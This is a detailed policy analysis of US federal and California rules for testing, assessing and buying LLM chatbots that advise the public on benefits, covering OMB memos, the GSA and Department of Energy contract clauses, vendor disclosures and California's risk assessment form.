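In the rule on reassessment, Vought defines a significant modification as one that changes the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. When a vendor replaces its model, the agency cannot know whether the change was significant until it has tested the new model. The specimen avoids this problem by requiring a retest after any change.

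The memo gives the person filling in the third entry little help with privacy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared OMB's guidance with ten privacy challenges drawn from a three-day panel of 12 experts. The guidance gave direction on two of them, staff skills and the wider use of systems with privacy protections, and did not fully address the other eight. GAO also found that the guidance does not specify the types of known privacy risks that agencies should consider when they set policy. M-25-21 does mention one, that a model may reveal sensitive details of the data used to develop it. But it does so in a passage on sharing data, well before the instructions for the assessment, so an official filling in the entry could easily miss it. GAO made two recommendations, and OMB did not comment on the draft. According to the trade site ExecutiveGov, GAO also wanted OMB to issue guidance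 on evaluating and auditing AI models and on performance metrics, which would help with testing too.

### What the independent reviewer must do

The independent reviewer must work for the agency and have had no part in developing the system. The reviewer reads the impact assessment and identifies concerns or gaps. The agency must include any comments in the assessment and show them to the official deciding whether to accept the risk.

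The duty ends there, so the reviewer need not run the chatbot, read its answers or know anything about testing LLMs. The reviewer may also report to the same director as the developers. The launch does not depend on the reviewer's approval, and nobody has to answer the comments. In the specimen, the director could sign an hour after learning that the test contained no question about a deceased spouse's overpayment. The analyst's note would still be useful later as proof that the director knew about the omission.

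Young gave this job to the Chief AI Officer, an AI oversight board or an office that already tested systems. The reviewers had to look at the test results as well as the assessment, and to ensure that the system worked as intended and that its benefits outweighed its risks. The agency also had to make the review part of a release process such as the Authorization to Operate, the security approval that federal information systems need. These reviewers were harder to ignore, but they too could work entirely from documents, so they would probably have missed any error the testers had missed.

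Some agencies have struggled with even the lighter version. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported that a NASA spokesperson described the agency's one high-impact use as properly safeguarded, while NASA's inventory listed the independent review as incomplete. The Department of Energy had waived independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although it had classed the tool as not high-impact, which meant no waiver was needed. Asking a colleague to read an assessment should be one of the easier minimum practices, so outsiders have good reason to ask why an agency has not done it.

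### Sample sizes, failure rates and repeated runs

Neither memo sets a minimum number of test questions. Young's memo called for "adequate testing", and Vought's, M-25-21, omits the word "adequate". An agency that asked its chatbot 20 well-chosen questions could make a fair case that it had complied with M-25-21. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) comes closer to a standard. Its background section says a test set should be large enough to give statistically relevant results and should represent the data as a whole, but this is a description of good practice, not a binding requirement.

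OMB also sets no maximum failure rate and does not require agencies to set their own. This may be the more serious omission, because a team that has not decided in advance how many harmful answers are too many will be tempted to accept whatever number it gets, particularly if the launch date has been announced. OMB could have required each agency to write down its own limit before seeing the results. A single limit for the whole government would make little sense, because the uses presumed high-impact range from medical devices to translation.

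Neither memo requires testers to run the same prompt more than once. In the earlier example, the model gave the wrong appeal period 5% of the time. A tester who asks that question once has only a 5% chance of seeing the wrong answer. Asking it 20 times raises the chance of seeing the wrong answer at least once to 64%. The memos may omit this requirement because they cover all kinds of AI, including many older systems that always give the same output for the same input.

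M-25-21 offers some support to an official who wants a larger budget for testing. It calls its minimum practices "an initial baseline" and encourages agencies to add their own. The risks it lists include those from outputs that are unreliable or not robust, such as a chatbot's answers that change from one day to the next. It also says risk management should be proportionate to the anticipated risk. That is a good argument for testing with thousands of questions when a wrong answer can cost someone their income, but an official who anticipates little risk can use the same sentence to justify very few.

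### The status of red-teaming

The 2024 minimum practices did not require agencies to red-team their AI, and the 2025 practices don't either. In her advice on buying generative AI, Young encouraged agencies to write risk management requirements into their contracts, including a requirement for the results of internal or external testing. That testing was to include red-teaming for problems such as discriminatory, misleading or unsafe outputs. She was thinking particularly of "dual-use foundation models", broadly the most powerful general-purpose models, which people could also use for dangerous purposes.

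An agency that followed this advice might have received a report on the vendor's product, but it would still have had no duty to red-team its own chatbot, even a rights-impacting one. Vought's 2025 memo dropped the recommendation and does not mention red-teaming, but it did not end any requirement to red-team, because none existed.

His list of sources of risk includes deliberate manipulation of AI, such as tricking a system into misclassifying an input. The agency should arguably consider this in its impact assessment, but it can do so in one sentence, without testing any manipulation. A test that reflects expected real-world outcomes will consist mostly of ordinary questions from honest people. It may well include nobody who spends ten messages building up a false story about their eligibility, although several such people will probably turn up among a million questions a year.

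### The argument over lighter rules

Vought's main reason for the new rules is that bureaucracy has kept useful AI from the public. He wants risk policies to contain only the requirements needed for trustworthy use, and he wants officials to be able to understand and carry them out. The 2024 practices for rights-impacting AI took up about seven pages, and the 2025 practices take up about two. The shorter rules may work better for a benefits office with a couple of employees who understand LLMs, because those employees are more likely to read them.

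A shorter clause saves reading time but very little work. Somebody still has to decide how many questions to ask the chatbot, who will grade the answers, and what counts as a failure. If OMB does not give guidance on these points, every agency has to decide them for itself, and some will make whatever choices let them launch the chatbot.

Delay can also harm the public, so Vought is right to include the effects of not using AI in the assessment. If the specimen assistant would spare 250,000 callers a year a 22-minute wait, holding it back for six months would add about 46,000 hours of waiting. Young addressed this problem by allowing limited releases. An agency that had tested its chatbot could open it to a small share of claimants and monitor it closely before offering it to everyone. Some people would then benefit early, and any undiscovered error would affect fewer claimants.

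Vought also wants to save money by having agencies reuse each other's assessments of AI performance. This should work reasonably well for a model that several agencies buy, but less well for a finished chatbot, because a test against one agency's manual cannot show whether the same model will read another's correctly.

Critics have so far focused on agencies that did not comply. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that without these practices, some of the riskiest federal tools have no real oversight and agencies have no way to validate their performance. He was less critical of the 2025 memo itself, which he said kept a significant number of the Biden administration's practices. In his view, agencies had little excuse for being late because they had been working on those practices since March 2024. Darrell West of Brookings also rejected the government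 shutdowns as an excuse for the Department of Homeland Security.

Anex-Ries is right that the 2025 memo keeps requirements for testing, impact assessment, human oversight and appeals, but the standards for meeting them are weaker. A separate duty to test for disparities adds protection even though federal civil rights law still binds every agency, because people can't easily tell when a chatbot has treated them worse than others. A claimant who gets a wrong answer in Spanish will seldom know that the assistant answers the same question correctly in English, so unless the agency compares the answers, probably nobody will.

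The loss of public notice has a similar effect. Anyone can still look up a system in the inventories that agencies publish, but few people with a question about their rent will search a list of 3,611 entries to find out whether their answer came from AI. People who do not know this are less likely to check the answer or to report a mistake as an AI error.

The 2025 changes probably matter less for rare harmful outputs than either side thinks. An agency following Young's memo could have asked 300 realistic questions, seen no bad advice about appeals, concluded in good faith that it had sufficiently reduced the risk, and launched an assistant that misled 100 people a year. The old condition would have helped most with systems that failed their tests. It was worth having because those systems can do great damage, but it gave no protection against errors the tests missed.

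### How agencies carry out the duty

Vought gave agencies until September 30, 2025 to send OMB a compliance plan and publish it, and they must submit another every two years until 2036. An agency that neither uses AI nor expects to can instead submit a statement saying so. A compliance plan explains how an agency will follow the whole memo, so it need not describe how anyone will test a particular chatbot. The inventories are more useful for learning how a system is tested, because agencies use them to report on each practice for each system.

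According to FedScoop, the VA added risk management sections to its inventory and filled in nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four other uses or moved them back to the pre-deployment stage, where the deadline did not apply. This is partly the memo's purpose, since an agency is supposed to stop using a system that does not comply. Such fields make it easy to spot a missing step, but they provide little information about how well the agency carried out each step.

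The Department of Labor paused or ended any use that did not meet the requirements. Its new inventory lists one high-impact use, a program that removes personal information. After the deadline, the State Department's inventory still had no information about appeals for either of its two remaining high-impact uses, and the Environmental Protection Agency's only deployed high-impact use had not met all the requirements. FedScoop's survey relied on inventories and what agencies told it, so it is better evidence of missing paperwork than of bad testing.

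*Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) describes a review of AI records at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration. The reviewers interviewed program managers and data scientists and examined the documents behind five AI uses. One use had documents setting out numerous testing procedures, and the other four had no testing documentation.

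The IRS research unit that oversees the inventory said staff had checked the data for each use and whether it suited the purpose, but had not made it a priority to document or standardize the checks. This may well be true, but nobody can repeat an unrecorded test after the vendor changes its model, and an independent reviewer cannot find the gaps in it. Five cases are too few to support a percentage for the IRS, let alone for the government, but they show that an agency can believe it has met the duty when it has almost no records to show an auditor.

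The inspector general recommended standard procedures for judging data quality, and IRS management said it had already introduced them. The IRS also agreed to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline. The memo requires an agency to stop using a high-impact system that does not comply. In a separate review, GAO found that the IRS had no process for ensuring that its AI investments contributed to agency-wide goals. Without such a process, the agency will find it hard to support the statement of expected benefit at the start of each assessment.

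Some agencies have reported too little for outsiders to check. The Small Business Administration published no AI inventory from 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA falls short on mandated AI disclosure GAO warns*, and released its first in March 2026. This may have done little harm, since officials told GAO that the seven listed uses were still in early development.

Agencies also lose much of what they learn about testing. For its report on acquisitions, GAO examined 13 AI purchases, with 44 contracts and agreements, at the Department of Defense, the Department of Homeland Security, the VA and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government. None of the four systematically collected lessons from its purchases, such as which testing requirements to put in a contract. OMB wants agencies to share such knowledge through an online repository, but officials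 at all four said they were not prepared to share it because their own policies did not require them to collect it. All four accepted GAO's recommendation to change those policies. Until they do, a benefits agency writing its first chatbot test may have to start from scratch even if another department has already written a good one.

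## What vendors must disclose to federal buyers

To complete its impact assessment, the benefits agency needs its vendor to tell it which model the assistant uses, what instructions and filters the vendor has added, and which weaknesses the developer has already found. Federal rules now require the agency to ask for some of this information. But OMB wrote the most detailed of those rules to keep political bias out of the government's AI, and a vendor can answer every required question without revealing how often its product gives wrong advice about benefits.

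### Why agencies depend on their sellers

Agencies seldom get a copy of the model they pay for. They send prompts to computers run by the developer or a cloud company and receive answers. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, reported that agencies can now use Anthropic's Claude models at 40% off, with no minimum purchase. They pay by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. Robles (2026), in *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI*, reported that OpenAI's federal offer also moved from a flat fee to payment by use.

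Paying per use suits testing well because an agency can buy a few thousand answers before committing further. The agency can see the model's answers, but not what errors other customers have reported or whether the developer changed the model overnight.

The agency may not deal directly with the model's developer. For example, it might hire a contractor to build the benefits assistant, and the contractor might get the model through a cloud company that resells it. The developer knows how it trained the model, the contractor knows what the hidden instructions contain, and the agency knows its own manuals. None of them knows how often the assistant fails until someone tests the assembled product.

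A buyer's question about a model has to pass through two companies before it reaches anyone who can answer it, and the developer has little reason to reply. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, point out that a model's provider may have no contract with the government, or may not know that it is supporting one. In the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026), contractors similarly complained that most of them integrate or use a model they don't own, so they can't guarantee its neutrality. They have an interest in lighter duties, but they are right that a contractor's promise about somebody else's model is only as reliable as what the developer has told the contractor.

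### General contract terms

OMB's general rules for buying AI are in M-25-22, issued the same day as M-25-21. Contracts must specify who owns the data and results, and must bar the vendor from training commercial products on the agency's non-public data without explicit consent. An agency that wants this protection for its test questions should have the contract name them as agency data. Other terms guard against lock-in, where an agency depends so much on one vendor that leaving is impractical. For high-impact AI, the contract must let the agency carry out the minimum practices and monitor the system's performance.

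M-25-22 leaves each agency to decide what evidence to demand. Its 2024 predecessor, M-24-18, had gone further on generative AI and encouraged agencies to obtain documentation of the vendor's testing and red-teaming. Young's memo had little chance to influence contracts, because it applied only to solicitations from late March 2025 and OMB replaced it on April 3. (A solicitation is the document in which an agency invites offers.)

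### What every purchase of an LLM requires

OMB became more specific in December 2025 with M-26-04, which carries out the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), repeats the order's two principles. Under "truth-seeking", an LLM must answer truthfully when a user wants facts or analysis, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into its outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

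The memo covers any LLM that an agency buys, however the agency will use it, apart from national security systems and models under a free open-source license. It also covers LLMs inside larger software products. The duty to request information is therefore much wider than the duty to test. If the agency decides that the plain version of the assistant isn't high-impact, it may skip the test and the impact assessment, but it must still put four requests in the solicitation:

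1. An acceptable use policy, in which the developer usually sets out appropriate and inappropriate uses. The agency should check that the policy allows advice to the public about benefits.
2. Model, system or data cards, which usually include a summary of the training and scores on standard tests. Vought notes that few vendors produce all three kinds.
3. Resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides.
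4. A way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. A general inbox is enough.

Only the cards are likely to contain test results, and those results will cover questions the developer chose. A vendor can supply all four items without ever having asked its model a question about benefits.

Agencies must also obtain enough information to judge whether the model follows the principles, and they may ask for more than the minimum. Vought's list of additional items is quite good, and several would help the owner of the benefits assistant.

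| What the agency may request | What it could reveal about the benefits assistant |
|---|---|
| Training steps that affect how factual the outputs are | Whether the developer trained the model to rely on documents it receives |
| System-level prompts, especially on incomplete or contradictory information | Whether a built-in instruction pushes the model to answer when the manual is silent |
| The types of output that filters restrict | Why it might refuse a question about leaving an abusive husband |
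| The use of red-teaming to guard against biased output | Whether anyone keeps looking for slanted answers |
| Bias evaluations and their methods | Whether answers change when only the political slant of a question changes |
| Scores for accuracy, honesty and helpfulness, sometimes in several languages | Whether the model is weaker in Spanish |
| Changes made by a vendor that did not develop the model | Which company wrote the filters and instructions |

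The agency may also ask about features that make a model cite its sources. A claimant who can see the passage an answer is based on might notice that it comes from an outdated manual.

In a footnote, Vought adds that agencies may decide that public-facing LLMs need additional documentation. An official who wants more evidence can cite the footnote, but it doesn't require agencies to ask for more. The red-teaming item concerns only bias, and a vendor could satisfy it by describing its red-teaming program without disclosing any findings.

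Vought advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A benefits office loses little by following this advice, because inspecting the weights would not show how often the model fails, but it does lose the ability to keep a fixed copy of the model. If a claimant complains in March about an answer she got in November, the agency may be unable to rerun the model that gave it.

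Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give their staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles. They should amend existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before exercising an option to extend. The memo expires on December 11, 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise. Terms in signed contracts would presumably survive the memo's expiration, so an agency signing a long contract now should write its requirements into the contract instead of relying on a reference to the memo.

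### Harms outside the two principles

M-26-04's truth-seeking principle covers the most worrying error in the benefits assistant, a wrong appeal deadline, because that is a false answer to a factual question. But the disclosures it requires concern the model's general accuracy, and a model can be very accurate about history and science and still confuse two similar benefit programs.

An answer can also be truthful and neutral but still do harm. Suppose a claimant has 60 days to appeal but must ask within 10 days to keep receiving payments during the appeal. An assistant that mentions only the 60-day deadline has said nothing false, but she may lose several months of income before she learns about the other deadline. Neither principle clearly covers this kind of omission.

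Several other harms fall further outside the disclosure requirements. The assistant might reveal one claimant's medical details to another, follow instructions hidden in an uploaded letter, give useless advice to a person who mentions suicide, or refuse a legitimate question. The requirements also use "bias" in a special sense. Vought's example of a bias test uses pairs of prompts on political topics, so a model could pass it and still serve disabled claimants badly.

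OMB intended M-26-04 to complement its other memoranda, and M-25-21 requires agencies to consider privacy and civil rights for high-impact uses. Long questionnaires also favor large vendors with staff to complete them. Vought allows agencies to use the disclosures to judge offers on matters beyond the memo's subject, provided that the solicitation includes the relevant evaluation factors. An official who wants evidence on privacy or omissions therefore has to think of it before the agency invites offers, often months before anyone plans a test.

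### How the Department of Energy applies the memo

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a May 8 acquisition letter to the officials who sign its contracts, shows what an agency can add to OMB's requirements. OMB requires an impact assessment only before use. The department wants one before it issues a solicitation, or before award for simplified purchases, and adjusts the work to three levels of impact. Before awarding a high-impact contract, it also needs written agreement from the Chief AI Officer, a legal review, cybersecurity approval and, where relevant, a privacy review. The earlier assessment is better because an agency that discovers a gap before award can still choose another vendor.

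In the letter, Energy also tells contracting officials to ask for a bias testing plan in solicitations and to include minimum accuracy and performance thresholds, which OMB does not require. Energy requires testing of AI systems for accuracy, bias, security vulnerabilities and operational robustness before deployment, and does not limit this requirement to high-impact uses. The letter gives no figures, so an office could comply with an accuracy threshold of 90%, which would allow 100,000 wrong answers a year from an assistant like the one in the example. But the office would have to choose a number and disclose it to bidders, which most agencies do not do.

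The contract clause attached to the letter covers more than ideology. Contractors must document known limitations and failure modes, including the subjects on which outputs are less reliable. They must give advance written notice of material changes that are reasonably likely to affect the accuracy, neutrality or safety of outputs, and they must recheck the system's compliance every year. If the department asks, they must also provide information about red-teaming before deployment, system prompts that materially affect behavior, and accuracy tests in fields relevant to the government's use. Because contractors provide this information only on request, the request should go on the project's schedule well before launch.

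Rare errors are hard to cover in a contract. One provision requires the contractor to correct inaccurate outputs at no extra cost once the government reports that they are "repeated or systemic". Two misled claimants a week among about 19,000 answers may not appear to meet either description. The agency would first have to find several of the bad answers and recognize that they are related.

The letter has large gaps in its coverage. It applies where AI is "a predominant function" of the purchase, whereas OMB also wants information about LLMs inside other products. A case management system with a minor chatbot feature could therefore meet OMB's description but not Energy's. The letter also excludes management and operating contracts for now. Companies and universities run most of the national laboratories under such contracts, so much of the department's most advanced AI work is not yet covered.

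### The GSA clause

GSA negotiates contracts that other agencies buy from, so its wording can apply to many more purchases than Energy's. It published a draft AI clause in March 2026 and a revision in June, then announced the final version on September 28. The clause took effect on October 19, according to Inside Government Contracts, a blog by the law firm Covington. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a departure from its regulations that serves as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. Contracting officers can choose whether to add the clause to existing contracts, so an agency that bought its chatbot in 2025 may have none of the rights below.

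GSA's AI contract clause applies when an LLM is a material feature of the product and handles government data, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The benefits assistant would qualify. The clause overrides conflicting terms of service, so a vendor can't use its standard terms to forbid a test that the clause allows.

The final wording on truthfulness is milder than in the drafts and mainly requires vendors to try. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, quotes it as requiring "reasonable efforts" to make the LLM prioritize "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" when users want facts. The LLM must also acknowledge uncertainty.

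The testing rights are more valuable. The government may run automated assessments of the LLM for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, and may suspend use at any time. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) adds that the government can run its own benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring method, on the system as deployed and configured for its users. The contractor must make best efforts to supply the tools. For the benefits assistant, the government can therefore test the finished chatbot as well as the model inside it.

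If a system works through several steps and records them, the clause also requires the contractor to provide a summary of those steps that includes the sources the system retrieved. A tester who sees a wrong income limit could then find out whether the search step returned an old manual or the model misread the current one. The two faults need different repairs, and without the summary the team may spend a week on the wrong one.

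GSA requires contractors to use reasonable efforts to let an agency try a new model alongside the old one before the switch, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. At three minutes per answer, one grader would need 30 hours for the 600 questions in the specimen assessment, which fits either period. Ten thousand questions would take 500 hours, so an agency looking for rarer errors would need several graders, or a program to do most of the grading.

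When a change degrades performance or truthfulness, materially increases bias, or weakens safeguards, the contractor must report it within seven days of identifying it. The benefits assistant gives about 19,000 answers a week. If the change made it misstate a deadline once in 1,000 answers, about 19 people would be misled in that week, and more before the contractor noticed the problem. The Energy Department's requirement for advance notice is better on this point, at least for changes the contractor makes.

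Both periods depend on the company that controls the model. If a third party retires the model, the contractor only has to pass on the notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor when it is available. Zava gives a current example. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic told developers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on November 30. Those 61 days are enough for a small agency to retest its chatbot if someone is ready to begin, but not very long if it first has to write the test questions.

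Most of the public argument has concerned ideology. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, welcomed the removal of most references to "unbiased AI principles", which she considered technically and contractually unworkable. Contractors must still supply documentation and testing methods related to those principles on request. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, agreed that the government should test for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an official could still use the wording to pressure a vendor, though he called the final version a better balance.

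Their worry is reasonable, because a vendor can't design a test for a term that nobody has defined. For a benefits office, though, the right to test the deployed product matters far more than the dispute over neutrality. That right is of little use to an agency that has no test questions of its own.

### What a system card would tell the agency

Of the four items OMB requires, the card deserves the most attention. Developers of frontier models, the most capable ones at any time, often publish cards of a hundred pages or more, so an official may reasonably assume that the answer is somewhere in the card. If the benefits assistant runs on a frontier model, the assistant's owner can use the usual parts of the card roughly as follows.

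| Usual content of the card | What the assistant's owner can learn | What the owner still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of training | The kinds of data used, and often a date after which the model knows little | Whether it prefers the agency's current manual to older rules it met in training |
| Scores on standard tests | How it compares with other models in reasoning and general knowledge | How often it is wrong about benefits |
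| Tests for invented facts | Whether it tends to guess when it doesn't know | Whether it guesses about appeals when the search step finds nothing |
| Refusals of harmful and harmless requests | Whether it refuses too much or too little | What happens after the vendor and the agency add filters |
| Bias tests | Whether answers vary with politics or with the people described | Whether claimants who write in Spanish get worse advice |
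| Dangerous abilities, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks | Whether the developer thought the model safe to release | Almost nothing about ordinary claimants |

The card is most useful for choosing between models and planning tests. If it shows that the model tends to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs, the agency should write test questions in which a claimant confidently states the wrong deadline. If the card has no Spanish results, the agency should write more Spanish questions than it had planned.

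An agency can't get the assistant's failure rate from the model card. If the card lists a score of 97% on a test of short factual questions, the share of false answers in actual use could be lower than 3%, because the assistant can draw on the manual, or higher, because claimants ask long and confused questions about rules that change every year. Developers also tend to report scores to one decimal place, so an error that occurs once in 10,000 answers (0.01%) would disappear in the rounding even if the developer had happened to test for it.

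The card also describes the model at its release, and the model that answers claimants a year later may be different. An agency should keep the card it relied on, record the exact model version, and ask for a new card whenever that version changes. Even a complete set of cards would not cover the contractor's instructions, search and filters, so the agency has to ask about those separately. Some states have forms for this, and the GovAI Coalition, a group of mostly local governments, has a fact sheet for vendors to complete.

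### What the government tests before release

The federal government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests some frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two agreements in August 2024, when the center was called the US AI Safety Institute, and gave it access to major new models before and after release.

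The center mainly tests whether a model could threaten national security, for example by helping someone attack computer networks or make a biological weapon. It tests the developer's model, usually before any agency has built a product with it, so a government test is not approval of an agency's own assistant.

The center has published some results, including reports in late 2024 on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. M-26-04 gives agencies no right to see the unpublished results. Energy's clause lets the department request information about red-teaming and adversarial testing "performed" before deployment. Since the clause doesn't specify who performed the testing, a contracting officer could argue that it covers the government's tests, though a contractor that only resells the model may never have seen them.

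Tech Jack Solutions, a trade site, reported in the spring of 2026 that GSA and the center had announced a joint effort to improve how the government evaluates AI models and services for procurement. If they produce a shared set of tests, small agencies could compare vendors without each inventing a method. Each agency would still have to write the questions about its own programs.

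## State executive orders and laws

A state unemployment office that ran a benefits assistant would have to check the governor's executive orders, state statutes and the state technology department's standards for its duties. California has the most detailed rules of the states compared here. Its requirement to test generative AI is in an administrative manual, which officials can change without a vote.

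### Orders, statutes and standards

A governor's executive order takes effect quickly, but it binds only the agencies under the governor, and a successor can revoke it unilaterally. The public usually cannot enforce it. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) contains a typical disclaimer that it creates no enforceable rights against the state, so someone who lost money because an agency ignored the order could not sue under it.

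A statute needs the legislature's vote and stays in force until the legislature changes it or it expires. Its wording determines whether anyone can enforce it in court.

State technology offices' standards supply details that executive orders and statutes leave out, and the standards change more often. California first published its risk assessment form in January 2024 and had revised it three times by August 2025. Agencies must follow these standards because an executive order or statute gives the technology office its authority.

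*Executive Order N-12-23* (State of California, 2023), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2023, called for a study of generative AI and a deliberate process for evaluating and deploying it. In March 2024, the California Department of Technology (2024) issued procurement guidelines that gave agencies a trial period for the risk assessment until July 1, and it planned a final policy for 2025. Each agency still decided for itself whether to buy the technology. A state official, Marino, told StateScoop that "the departments themselves are responsible for whatever risk" results from using it.

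California's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act* (2024) then wrote parts of the order into law. Since January 1, 2025, a state agency that uses generative AI to communicate directly with people about services or benefits has had to disclose that use and explain how to reach a human employee. *Cal. Gov. Code § 11549.66* (2024) requires chatbots to display the disclaimer prominently throughout the conversation. This is more than M-25-21 requires, since Vought dropped the duty to notify users.

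### California's testing clause

California's policy on artificial intelligence, which begins with the State Administrative Manual's *Artificial Intelligence Introduction*, has required testing since February 2025. The requirement, in section 4986.6, applies to agencies under the governor when they run a proof of concept to try out a technology or build a minimum viable product, a first version with only the essential features. They must "validate the performance, accuracy, and relevance of GenAI" by assessing whether its outputs "meet the desired quality and application standards".

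This is probably the most demanding testing clause in the state rules compared here, because it covers generative AI of every risk level and requires the agency to check accuracy. But it specifies no method, sample size or threshold, and the agency decides what quality it wants. An office could comply by asking the assistant 20 questions and requiring 19 correct answers.

The clause itself also does not require every system to go through a proof of concept or a first version, so an office that bought a finished chatbot might argue that it had built neither. The state's separate rules for IT projects, which agencies must also follow, may close this gap, but an outsider should ask which stage the agency thinks it tested.

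Some of the practical conditions are stricter than the duty. A proof of concept must run in an approved "sandbox", an isolated environment, and may use only public data. The 300 questions in the specimen assessment came from last year's call records, so the office would probably have to wait until it tested the first version to use them, and then scan them for personal information. That protects claimants, but removing details can make a question easier. For example, a woman's question about her late husband's overpayment and her own part-time job may confuse the assistant because of those details. The office could keep the question difficult by rewriting it about an invented claimant in the same situation.

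The first version must run in an approved production environment, but all testing must happen in a separate test environment so that testers don't disrupt the live service. Both copies need the same manual, instructions and filters. Otherwise, testers will be evaluating a different chatbot from the one claimants use.

The manual also directs agencies to address risks that include bias, "bad actors" and hallucination, in which a model makes something up. The California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* requires tests for each of these risks, as well as for privacy and security. Testing for bad actors presumably means trying hostile prompts. This may be the closest any of these states' rules come to compulsory red-teaming, although the policy does not use the term or specify how rigorous the testing must be.

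### The risk assessment form

Before awarding a contract, a California agency must complete the California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025). The requirement also covers renewals, systems the agency builds itself and free tools into which employees enter state data. In Part 1, the agency's chief information officer rates the system as low, moderate or high risk. This rating is the highest of the risk levels for the use, the data and the harm a security breach could do.

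Chatbots for residents and assessments of eligibility for income assistance are listed as moderate risk, but processing personal or confidential information makes a system high-risk. The plain version of the benefits assistant would therefore be listed as moderate risk. However, claimants will type in their medical and financial details even if a notice on the page tells them not to, so a cautious officer might rate it high-risk. The version that asks about age, income and household is more clearly high-risk. Either rating requires completing Part 2 and consulting the technology department before the contract is awarded.

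The security rating is poorly suited to assessing the risk of wrong answers. It comes from a federal standard for information systems, and the officer has to consider unauthorized disclosure, unauthorized changes to information, and loss of service. An assistant that misstates an appeal deadline can cause a claimant to lose her appeal without any of these occurring.

Part 2 lists mandatory safeguards, and its instructions require agencies to meet all of them, although each has a "not applicable" box. One is that the workflow "includes human verification to ensure accuracy and factuality of the output". The form defines human verification as a review before anyone uses the output. A public chatbot can't literally meet this requirement, because claimants read its answers within seconds. Checking each answer first would delay claimants and, at three minutes per answer, a million answers a year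 would take 50,000 hours to check, or about 25 full-time employees.

An office could avoid the problem by having staff approve a few hundred answers in advance and limiting the assistant to those answers. The form's list of sample safeguards includes something similar for common questions. The assistant could still choose the wrong answer, but it could no longer invent a deadline. It would also be much less useful to someone with an unusual case. The alternative is to treat regular checks of a sample of answers as human verification, which is more practical but hard to reconcile with the definition. An outsider reviewing a California chatbot should first check how the agency handled this line.

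Another mandatory safeguard is that the system "will not have the potential to degrade public services". An official could not honestly promise that about a chatbot. Asking how likely and how large the harm would be is more useful, because the official could answer with test results.

Part 2 asks how the system's owners will identify hallucinations and how customers can have an error corrected. The officer answers in a box and does not have to attach any results. Another question, about how the owners will "test, evaluate, and verify", concerns changes in the system's risk level rather than the accuracy of its answers.

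For public chatbots, the form's sample safeguards include a test plan with "various crafty prompts" meant to provoke unintended responses. This is red-teaming, although the form does not call it that, and officials can cite the form when requesting money for it. Another sample safeguard is using representative test cases to see how a model behaves across different groups of people. Agencies may choose other safeguards instead of either one.

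The chief information officer and the information security officer, or their equivalents, sign the form. It has no signature line for anyone who knows the benefit rules. The agency must submit a new form if it turns on additional generative AI features, but this requirement might not apply if a vendor replaces the model without adding a feature. The completed form is confidential and may be exempt from public records requests, so claimants and journalists may never learn what the agency wrote.

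The California Department of Technology's *New SIMM 150 GenAI Risk Assessment EZ Forms* offers a shorter, partly completed version of the assessment for low-risk office tools. This saves officials work, and 28 pages would be excessive for a tool that drafts agendas. But employees may later use the same tool for more serious work, as VA clinicians did with theirs, and the short form will then no longer match how the tool is used.

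### What California asks of vendors

California once had a vendor disclosure form, the California Department of General Services' *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Reporting and Factsheet* (2024). The July 2024 version had six items: the model and its version, the owner, a description, the use, the subject area, and an explanation of how the system was "not adversely affecting" decisions about matters such as housing, employment and health care. The last item presumed that there was no adverse effect. None of the six called for test results, so a vendor could complete the form truthfully without knowing whether its product worked.

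California abolished the form in 2025. According to the California Department of General Services' *Updated Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Procurement Requirements* (2025), bidders must now notify the state in writing if they will supply generative AI, or will use it for work that materially affects a state system, the state's risk or the contract. Bidders who do not may be disqualified. After a bidder gives notice, the agency's chief information officer assesses the risk, so the agency must now gather for itself the details that bidders were asked for on the old form.

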